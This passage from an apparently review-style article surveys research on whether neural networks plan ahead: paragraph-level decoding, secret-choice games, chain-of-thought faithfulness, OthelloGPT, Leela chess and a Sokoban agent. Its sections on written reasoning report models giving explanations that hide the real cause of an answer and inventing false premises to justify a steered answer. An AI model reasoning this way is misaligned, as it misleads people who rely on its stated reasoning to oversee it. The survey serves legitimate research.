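As a control, Pochinkov and colleagues also gave the model only the first few tokens of the real paragraph, without the earlier text. With five tokens it scored 0.50, so they describe the hidden state as holding about as much information as the next five tokens. Paragraphs generated from the moved hidden state are much less accurate in their details than in their subject. GPT-4o-mini rated 15% of them as sharing details with some supporting facts, compared with 3% of those from the linear map and 79% when the model wrote the paragraph again from the full text.

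One of the real paragraphs describes the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The linear map produced a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne, and the moved hidden state produced a conference with the year, date, place and field left blank. Both methods recovered the kind of paragraph that was coming but hardly any of its facts.

None of these controls measures how much of the next paragraph could be predicted from the earlier text. An article about migraines will probably continue with a paragraph about migraines, so a hidden state that recorded only the subject so far would easily beat an empty context. Revealing five tokens doesn't address this, because the model that receives them is given no other information about the article. A paragraph generated from the title alone, or from the paragraph before the break, would have been a more demanding comparison.

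A smaller experiment on Gemma 2 9B partly fills this gap by changing the subject at the break, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. If the hidden state only summarised the text so far, text generated from it at the break should still have been about blockchain. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for text generated from the tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break itself and 0.65 just after it. Information about the next paragraph therefore seems to appear only at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues call the model "relatively myopic" for this reason, but "myopic" here describes how late the information appears, not what the computation is for.

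The researchers had fixed the pairs of topics, so the model didn't have to choose the second one. In a similar test, they asked the model for a paragraph on cleaning a house and then one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. The model only has to look up the next topic in the prompt when the first paragraph ends, much as Qwen3 looks back for a rhyme near the end of a line. The paragraph break may trigger this lookup. When the researchers inserted a break five tokens early, the similarity to the second paragraph was already 0.45, though they report that this works only in certain cases.

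Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole response, a short list of the points it would cover, at the line break after the prompt. The decoded outline's subject was at least moderately similar to the response's in 54% of cases, but its details had at least minimal overlap with the response's in only 24%. The prompts had specified a type of text, a title, some topics and a rough length, so they already gave much of the subject. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, was decoded as one about dinosaurs. They conclude that this 3-billion-parameter model either doesn't plan at the scale of a whole document or stores the plan in a form that a linear map can't read.

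Moving a hidden state into an empty context shows that the model can use the information in that state when it has no other context, while the animal swap tests whether the model uses it when the prompt is still available. In the original article, Llama has access to all the preceding text, and Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how much its next paragraph depends on the hidden state at the break.

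### How far ahead, and along how many paths

The probes and maps in these studies learn from examples, so they may pick up regularities that play no part in the model's own computation. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by measuring how much two sets of hidden states have in common. They trained a network to compress each set into one of a limited number of codes, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. From these counts they calculated the mutual information,

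I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))],

with the sum running over all pairs of codes. Here A is the code for the hidden states of the prompt, and B is the code for the last hidden state from which the model predicts some later token. If A and B each have two equally common codes that always occur together, the result is log 2. If the codes are unrelated, it is 0. The researchers divided each result by the largest in the same experiment, so their figures show how the information changes with distance and not how much there is.

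Researchers trained small models with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-3 on artificial tasks. When the task was to continue strings that follow a formal grammar, the information about upcoming tokens fell to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens past the next one. Ma and Rui found a similar result in ordinary text, where probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than predictions from word frequencies.

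The other task was to find a path between two fixed nodes in a graph, given a shuffled list of edges. The information did not fall steadily. On paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the state that predicts the second of these nodes than with the state that predicts the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, which is also how to solve a path-star graph. On longer paths, the information stayed fairly high throughout. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

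How far ahead the information reaches therefore depends on the task. But mutual information can't distinguish planning from shared dependence on the prompt. The state that predicts a later token has access to the prompt through attention, so it would share information with the prompt's hidden states even if they hadn't prepared for that token. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat the measure as a direct sign of planning.

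In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a model keeps an alternative that it doesn't use. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. For problems the model solved, they compared how much the prompt's hidden states revealed about the unwritten correct path with how much those states revealed about the decoy. With ordinary training, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths, where the model was right 92% of the time, and 1.45 on long ones, where it was right 60% of the time.

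Since the prompt contains the edges of both correct paths, the hidden states are bound to carry some information about the unused one. The comparison with the decoy is stronger evidence, because a plain copy of the edge list would not favour the unused correct path over the decoy. The model has apparently worked out which paths reach the goal before it writes any of them. It need not have compared the correct paths with each other, because tracing edges back from the goal would cover both anyway. Suppressing the chosen path would test whether the model can use the alternative, as when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and the model wrote "habit" instead.

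## Answers chosen before they are written: twenty questions and written reasoning

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A language model playing the first role will reply that it has thought of something. If it has, its hidden states should contain a goal representation for that object, and its answers should depend on that representation. But it could instead improvise, giving answers that fit its earlier ones and settling on an object only when it has to name one.

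Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that models improvise when they play twenty questions. If the guesser gives up and the model names an object that fits all its answers, regenerating that reply will sometimes produce a different object that fits just as well. A player who had settled on an object at the start would name the same one each time. The paper gave no measurements, but the effect is easy to reproduce, and *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns it into a classroom exercise.

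### A firm choice or a leaning

The way transformers work strengthens this argument, because all the regenerated replies start from the same text and therefore from identical hidden states, so only sampling can make them name different objects. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies this to a game in which the model must secretly pick one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run has the same transcript at that point, so the secret choice can't differ between runs.

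The hidden states could still favour the same object in every run. If they made "piano" 90% likely when the model has to name its object, ten regenerated replies would include at least one other object about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Varied replies therefore show that the model had not firmly chosen an object, but the hidden states may still have favoured one. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the carrot couplet, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break.

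Identical replies would not prove that the model had chosen early either. The request to name the object is new text, and "piano" may become the likely answer only after the model processes that request.

### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to test for a hidden choice without asking for it directly. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs for each. A model that has one number in mind and answers honestly must satisfy

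P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1,

even if it picks a different number in each run.

Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never answered yes, so their total was 0. Only three models came within 0.2 of the correct total of 1. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 1.085, but this was probably a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. A model with one number in mind would total about 1 for either range.

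A total of 0 is weaker evidence. If a model gave 7 a probability of 0.4, "no" would still be the more likely answer to every question, including the one about 7. When the models did say yes, they said it disproportionately to 7, which people also tend to pick. With almost no randomness in the sampling, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in about 90% of runs and to 6 in about 9%. We would expect similar results from a model that chose 7 in nearly every game, but also from one that tended to say yes to 7 without having chosen it.

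In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked up to 250 questions comparing the secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model failed as soon as none of the 60 objects on their list fitted all its answers. GPT-4o mini failed in all 200 games, and GPT-4o finished only 13.5% of them. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step, it still finished only 21% of games, and giving it the correct rankings too raised this to 27.5%. GPT-4o evidently contradicts itself often even when it doesn't have to remember anything, so this game provides little evidence about hidden choices.

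### Newer models and private notes

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models choose one of ten numbers or one of ten objects. After each turn, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, which item it had selected. GPT-4o's reply changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, and at least once in nearly every game. Letting the models reason first didn't reliably help. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 38% to 54% with numbers, but lowered it from 38% to 27% with objects.

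Most of these models always took the most probable token, so the changes came mainly from the new questions and answers, not from chance. Even the leaning is therefore unstable, but training can make it steadier. When Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its probabilities close to those of its first reply, the rate of change fell from 37% to 14%.

They describe the changes as a hidden goal drifting, but Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no goal to drift. He found similar changes in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B when he only told them to choose secretly. The models can keep to a secret choice once it is in their text. When he wrote a particular choice into the conversation and called it secret, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and the changes almost disappeared.

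Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a model can't play such a game from the public conversation alone. Suppose "cat" and "car" both fit the guesses so far, and the player guesses "t". The correct answer is yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model gives the same probabilities of yes and no.

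The proof assumes that either word could be the secret. It doesn't apply to a model that always settles on "cat" after the same opening, since that model could answer correctly throughout without recording the word in the text. The result therefore rules out only a secret that varies between games with the same transcript.

The models Baldelli and colleagues tested don't seem to use this loophole. The researchers played Hangman with four open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they reply, and deleted the reasoning after each turn. After four turns, they made copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, testing five candidates that fitted the clues. The models confirmed the revealed word and rejected the rest in only 2% to 12% of games. When the researchers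 kept the reasoning from earlier turns, that share rose to between 82% and 98%. A short private note, updated at each turn, worked as well or better for the three larger models.

Shanahan and colleagues had suggested this remedy in 2023, noting that a model could record its object in a hidden monologue. It doesn't always work. In another of Baldelli's games, where the model plays a patient with a secret illness, Qwen3 32B was consistent only 16% of the time even with its earlier reasoning available.

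Models may still be able to represent a concept without writing it down. Anthropic reports that Claude can do so and can name the concept when asked.

### Reasoning towards an answer

A model that writes out its reasoning before its answer may favour that answer from the start and write reasons that lead to it, even though the answer appears to come from the reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's written explanation can leave out a cause of its answer. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". This pushed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards "(A)" on new questions, and the models often wrote explanations justifying the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. The biases tested in the paper lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The experiment does not show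 when the models arrived at their answers.

Lindsey and colleagues observed this process in one case with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and told the model that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. The circuit they traced suggests that it divided the suggested answer by five and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine, which led to 4. This resembles backward planning because the ending shaped the step before it, but the model didn't have to choose the ending because it was already in the prompt.

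More recently, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examined answers that the prompt doesn't supply. It reports that probes could read the final answer from a model's hidden states before the reasoning began. Steering the model along the probes' directions flipped some answers, and the model then sometimes introduced a false premise early in its reasoning to justify the new answer.

However, the researchers added the steering vector at every position after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer. The vector could have changed the answer while the model was writing it, even if the model hadn't stored one at the start, so they don't claim to have edited an early commitment. A cleaner test would steer only the last token of the prompt.

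*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines a simpler decision, whether to call an external tool. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, probes could predict this decision before the visible reasoning started, and steering the models with vectors taken from that point changed some decisions. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none, so the effect seems specific to the tool decision. However, the request often makes it obvious whether a tool would help.

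When a model is halfway through its reasoning and about to discuss option B, a probe for its final answer might appear to work because it detects that "B" is coming next. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends training another probe to predict the next option mentioned, then checking that the evidence for the final answer survives the comparison. In the paper's own tests on Qwen3-8B, a probe could still predict the final answer before the model had written any option. The paper couldn't establish whether the model used that information, because its steering method failed a preliminary check.

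### Where the answer becomes fixed

Researchers can also look for an early answer by interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) did this at successive points, with and without a hint in the prompt. With the hint, the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, while without it they often stayed uncertain until later. The researchers had expected the honest reasoning, produced without the hint, to show more reversals, but a measure of reversals distinguished the two groups barely better than chance. The honest reasoning mostly narrowed down the answer, with few visible changes of direction.

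*Concise-9B* (2026) applies a similar test every 2,048 tokens. It counts an answer as fixed at the first test where the forced answer, and every forced answer after it, matches the final one. This point tends to come long before the model writes the answer as its conclusion. But it still comes after at least 2,048 tokens of reasoning, so the test doesn't show that the model had the answer before it began.

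A forced answer shows what the model would say if it stopped reasoning at that point, which may differ from the answer it would reach if it continued. *Thought Anchors* (2025) addresses this by sampling many continuations after a given sentence, and many more after replacing it with a sentence that means something else, then comparing the final answers. If, hypothetically, 80 of 100 continuations reached a particular answer after the original sentence but only 30 of 100 did after the replacement, the choice of sentence would have a large effect on the answer.

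A sentence can score low on this test even if it affected the original run, because the model would have reached the same result by another route without it. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges that its analysis doesn't fully account for such cases.

The most influential sentences in a model's written reasoning may be those about how to proceed. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) looked for influential sentences by measuring how much attention each one receives from much later sentences. In reasoning by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, many of the sentences it found set out a plan or reflected on progress rather than adding facts or calculations. But attention is only indirect evidence of influence, and *Thought Anchors* warns that a sentence's position also affects this kind of measurement.

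In an example from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played a repeated game against an opponent that always cooperated. Its first ten sentences restated the instructions, and its forced answers during that stretch showed no settled view of the opponent. At about the eleventh sentence, it noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round, and the probability it gave to the correct description rose above chance. Removing that sentence changed its later predictions. This is one piece of reasoning from one game, but the model doesn't seem to have settled on its conclusion before it started writing.

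Deleting a sentence also deletes the hidden states at its tokens, so this kind of test can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the computations the model did while writing them.

### How a model's own text can change its course

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) try to explain why models seem to plan only a short distance ahead in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. Blondel and colleagues showed that a perfect next-token predictor takes every possible ending into account. Yet in many experiments, hidden states contain much less information about distant tokens than about the next few.

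Yan and colleagues suggest that the plan changes as the model writes. They describe the model as weighing possible responses by Bayes' rule:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s),

where s is a complete response and I is the prompt together with the text so far. P(s) is the model's general preference for that response in tasks of this kind, and P(I | s) measures how well the response accounts for the text. They argue that human prompts differ from the text a model would write, so the model is less certain what response a prompt calls for. At first, the general preference dominates. The model's own words are more familiar to it, and as they accumulate, the text has more influence.

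Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and the general preference is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If the prompt fits B twice as well as A, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so the model starts with a two-thirds probability of A. If the longer text later fits B 12 times as well as A, the weights become 0.8 and 2.4, and the probability of B is three-quarters. An early probe would detect that the model leaned towards A and would predict the ending poorly, even though the model had been planning throughout.

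It isn't clear why the model's own text should favour B. Words written while A was the likelier response would normally be evidence for A and so reinforce the false start. Yan and colleagues assume that familiar text helps the model follow the original instruction, but Bayes' rule alone doesn't imply this.

In their first experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to keep guessing the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses from different starting heights, always taking the most probable token. The researchers then used regression to predict later guesses from the hidden states. Predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead. But predictions eight tokens ahead, or about three numbers later, improved as the sequence went on. By the end, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and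 almost all of it in Qwen's.

Yan and colleagues interpret this as the models settling on a plan. The models could also have produced repetitive patterns, which are common when a model always takes the most probable token. Hidden states that recorded only the recent numbers would then predict the next ones well, as in Hanna and Ameisen's counting machine example. The researchers asked for independent guesses to limit this problem, but they report no comparison with a predictor given only the earlier numbers.

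The second experiment has a correct answer to compare with. The researchers drew 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, showed them to the model, and had it continue with 64 of its own. They then started again with only the model's numbers as examples. If unfamiliar text causes false starts, the first new number should be closer to the true mean when the examples are the model's own. The table gives the average first number over 100 trials.

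| True mean | Llama, after real samples | Llama, after its own | Qwen, after real samples | Qwen, after its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 | −14.3 | −13.0 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 | −29.5 | −29.1 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 | −50.9 | −50.4 |

Llama's results fit the prediction well when the true mean was 50, 10 or 0, but at 30 and −30 its first number was further from the mean after its own samples. None of Qwen's differences between the two conditions was statistically significant. Yan and colleagues note that significant bias occurred at fewer of the seven means after the model's own samples, but Qwen's results in that condition were also more variable, which makes bias harder to detect.

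After real samples, both models usually corrected the initial bias as they continued. This supports the narrower claim that a model's first step can be a poor predictor of where it ends up. The explanation based on familiar text has much less support, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether ordinary prose behaves the same way.

### What hidden states can carry and what needs text

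Hidden states can hold anything the model can work out from the text it already has, including a rhyme, a suggested answer or the likely solution to an easy question. But they can't hold the result of a random choice until the model has sampled a token that records it. Shkolnikov showed this difference by letting his models sample a choice and then adding it to the conversation. Their later answers agreed with that choice about 99% of the time. When he asked for reasons, the models' explanations also matched the choice, although it had been random.

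Text also helps when the work takes more steps than a model can do in its activations. Huang and colleagues tested this with a mind-reading trick. The model has to think of four numbers, then duplicate, move and remove them as instructed. If it follows the routine correctly, the last number left matches one it set aside earlier. DeepSeek-V3 named matching numbers in 4 of 150 trials without written reasoning and in 48 when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded in all 150.

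Even R1's perfect score doesn't show that it chose four numbers when first told to. The trick works with any starting numbers, so R1 could have waited until it was asked for the result, then picked the numbers and worked through all the instructions.

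## Networks that play Othello, chess and Sokoban

Most prompts allow many good responses, so researchers can rarely say what a language model's plan should contain. In a board game, they know the rules and can often compute the best moves, so they know what to look for inside a network and can check whether a plan would work. The evidence for planning is weak in a network that predicts legal Othello moves, stronger in one that chooses chess moves, and strongest in an agent that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

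### A board reconstructed from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so anyone who has only a list of the moves must work out who holds each square.

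In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of Othello moves to predict the next move. Each token was the name of a square, and the researchers gave the network no information about the board or the rules. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves were allowed but not which were good.

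On new games, OthelloGPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising whole games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

Probes could read the position from the network's hidden states. Li and colleagues' best probes, small networks themselves, misjudged fewer than 2% of squares, while the same kind of probe misjudged about 26% on an untrained network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a much simpler linear probe also works if the researcher labels the discs differently. Its accuracy rose from about 75% with the labels "black" and "white" to 99.6% with "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint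 of the player about to move. These labels suit a network that has to predict moves for both players in turn.

Both teams then changed the hidden states to find out whether OthelloGPT uses this information. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for a square where the opponent had a disc, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.10 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its predictions from before the change averaged 2.72 errors when compared with the same altered board.

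Later work suggests that the OthelloGPT result extends to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello games. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned several versions of the game with different rules and used a shared representation of the board for all of them. When the moves so far fitted two sets of rules, a network could track both resulting positions.

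### Many small rules

The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that OthelloGPT reconstructs the position by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. A person would instead replay the game one move at a time. OthelloGPT can't do this at one move per layer, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

A single neuron, a unit in one of the feed-forward layers, implements one of these rules. The rule concerns the squares A4, B4, C4 and D4, which form a line running in from the edge. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This means the player who has just moved, since the network is now predicting the other player's reply.

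Suppose Black has just played A4, White holds B4 and C4, and Black holds D4. Black's discs at the two ends trap the white ones, which turn black. All three squares now belong to Black, so the rule gives the right answer.

But suppose that Black already held B4, and that A4 was legal only because it trapped discs in another direction. Nothing changes colour on this line, so if C4 was white, it stays white. The neuron still fires, because it responds to whether the squares are occupied and not to who holds them, so it pushes the network towards the wrong answer for C4. According to the interim report, the network needs more layers to work out who holds such squares but eventually gets them right, apparently because other rules outweigh the mistake. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

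The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. The interim report counts 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. It identifies 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns for one move almost perfectly. However, switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5% on average.

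Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's predictions remained accurate when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees.

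Singh and colleagues then switched off all the neurons that a tree linked to one pattern. For squares away from the centre, this cut the probability of a move below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. The difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But the move kept at least a hundredth of its probability in more than nine in ten of the positions where the linked pattern made it legal, and they conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They also mention evidence for circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and don't follow compact rules.

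A "bag of heuristics" may not be the opposite of an algorithm. A reader commenting on the interim report points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If a network did all the checks at once, they could look like unrelated rules, even if a short procedure generated them all. Another reader doubts that a transformer of this size could use a tidier method. Which discs a move flips depends on who held them before, but a layer can't use its own result for one position to compute the next.

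These rules are local on the board, which is not one of the three senses of "local" that matter for text. The neuron's rule isn't short-range in the list of moves, because the disc at B4 may have been there for 40 moves.

### Why tracking the board is not planning

OthelloGPT's board state summarises the moves so far, and these experiments don't show that the network also represents a plan for later moves. Planning would not have improved its predictions on the random training games, because no move was chosen to prepare for another. Every legal move was equally likely, so the best prediction gave them all the same probability.

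The network encodes some squares that don't affect the next move. Rofin and colleagues traced part of this to the way a transformer reuses its parameters at every position, so it may not all be preparation for later moves. The network also doesn't always rely on a complete representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read all 64 squares correctly. Simpler cues may be enough once few squares are empty.

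Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, in which the players were presumably trying to win. That network would be a better place to look for planning, but they tested only whether its moves were legal and whether it tracked the board.

### How a later chess move affects the present one

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The network receives the whole position as input, so it does not have to reconstruct the board. The engine normally combines the network with a search through many lines of play, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone. It processes a position once and gives a probability to every legal move. Without search, it still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

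The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. Researchers can therefore examine or replace the hidden state at a single square. The experiments test whether the network represents a goal, but not whether its computation is myopic.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best sequence of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply. They discarded every puzzle that a weaker version of Leela could solve and every puzzle that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

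In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because it has computed the checkmate, its internal state at h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there yet.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its state at one square and layer with the state from the altered position. They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, which are

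log [p / (1 − p)],

where p is the move's probability.

In layer 10, replacing the state at the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the state at the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding h4, g6 and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. In later layers, the square of the immediate move, g6, became the most important.

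An attention head in layer 12 helps to explain this shift. It often carries information from the later move's square to the immediate move's square, where it can affect Leela's choice of move. Jenner and colleagues set this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections at once had much less effect.

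Other heads seem to compute the consequences of later moves. Leela has 29 heads whose attention follows a rook's possible moves, 27 for bishops and 22 for knights. In the example, a rook head could connect h4 to the king that the rook would attack from there. The researchers took puzzles that continue for more than three moves and blocked information leaving the later move's square through the heads for the relevant piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

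Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which square the player would move to on the turn after the immediate move, given the immediate move's square. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% partly reflects the choice of puzzles, since each has a single best line that Leela solves.

The interventions show that Leela's choice depends on the states at later squares, which resembles backward planning. But Leela can't carry a plan from one move to the next, because it receives each position as a new input and has to find the rook move again after Black's reply.

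Jenner and colleagues don't know exactly what method Leela uses. They were surprised that the square of the opponent's reply seemed to matter so little, though the reply may have been obvious in most of the puzzles. A network that had only learned to recognise common checkmating patterns would also need its state at h4, so the results don't show that Leela works through the moves in order.

### How far Leela looks ahead

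*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. Probes could still predict where the fifth move would land. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, their accuracy was low but higher than on an untrained network. The attention head in layer 12 also mattered for these later moves. Cruz suggests that seven moves is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

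How much a later move affects Leela's choice depends on the type of puzzle. The fifth move mattered most when the opponent had answered each of the player's first two moves by capturing on the square the player had just moved to. It hardly mattered when it captured the piece the opponent had just moved. A general search procedure wouldn't obviously treat these cases so differently, so Leela may use specialised methods for familiar types of tactic. Cruz found that Leela also uses different attention heads when checkmate is near.

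Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles and reports that disrupting the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other, which suggests that the network represents both. Comparing the lines would be closer to what people usually call planning, but the same result could occur if the network scored each first move separately and switched to the second-best move when the best one's score fell.

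A network can also find a winning line and not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the hidden states after each of Leela's layers into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move was Leela's first choice in a middle layer but not in its final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved under the same selection rules.

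The look-ahead seems to work normally in forgotten puzzles. Patching, removing the attention connection and probing all gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of its winning chances was also higher for the correct move than for the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favor safe moves. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela played a quiet move. When the researchers steered the network away from safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten. This supports their explanation, but a push towards aggressive play would probably help on these puzzles even without look-ahead, because the right move is usually a sacrifice.

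The same late layers add most of the network's playing strength. In a tournament between versions of Leela that stopped at different layers, the rating rose from about 1,120 at layer 11 to about 2,270 for the full network. A preference for safety is presumably useful in most positions and harmful in a few. These puzzles show that finding a good line represented in a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

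### An agent that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of floor and walls, pushing boxes onto target squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a version with an 8 × 8 grid, four boxes and four targets.

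Bush and colleagues' agent uses a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent learned from rewards over 250 million moves of its own play. It is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no simulator for predicting the results of its actions and no search procedure for comparing them. Yet Bush and colleagues note that DRC agents play Sokoban better than MuZero, which has built-in search.

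The agent is recurrent, so it keeps an internal state from one move to the next and updates it repeatedly with the same parameters. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Before each move, it updates all three layers three times, and each round of updates is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues define planning more strictly than the language-model studies do. By their definition, an agent plans only if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. A language model that chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming isn't obviously evaluating possible sequences by predicting their consequences.

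### Reading the agent's route

The researchers looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. The current board alone isn't enough to work out these labels, because they depend on what the agent does during the rest of the game.

Linear probes predicted both facts far better from the agent's internal state than from the board, though a more powerful program might predict more from the board than a linear probe can. Many studies of language models omit this comparison with the visible input. Giving a probe the agent's internal state at the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly improved its predictions, so the agent seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

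When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some plans had gaps or mistakes. The paths grew gradually, several at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Models given ordinary next-token training on path-star graphs failed to learn this step of working backwards from the goal.

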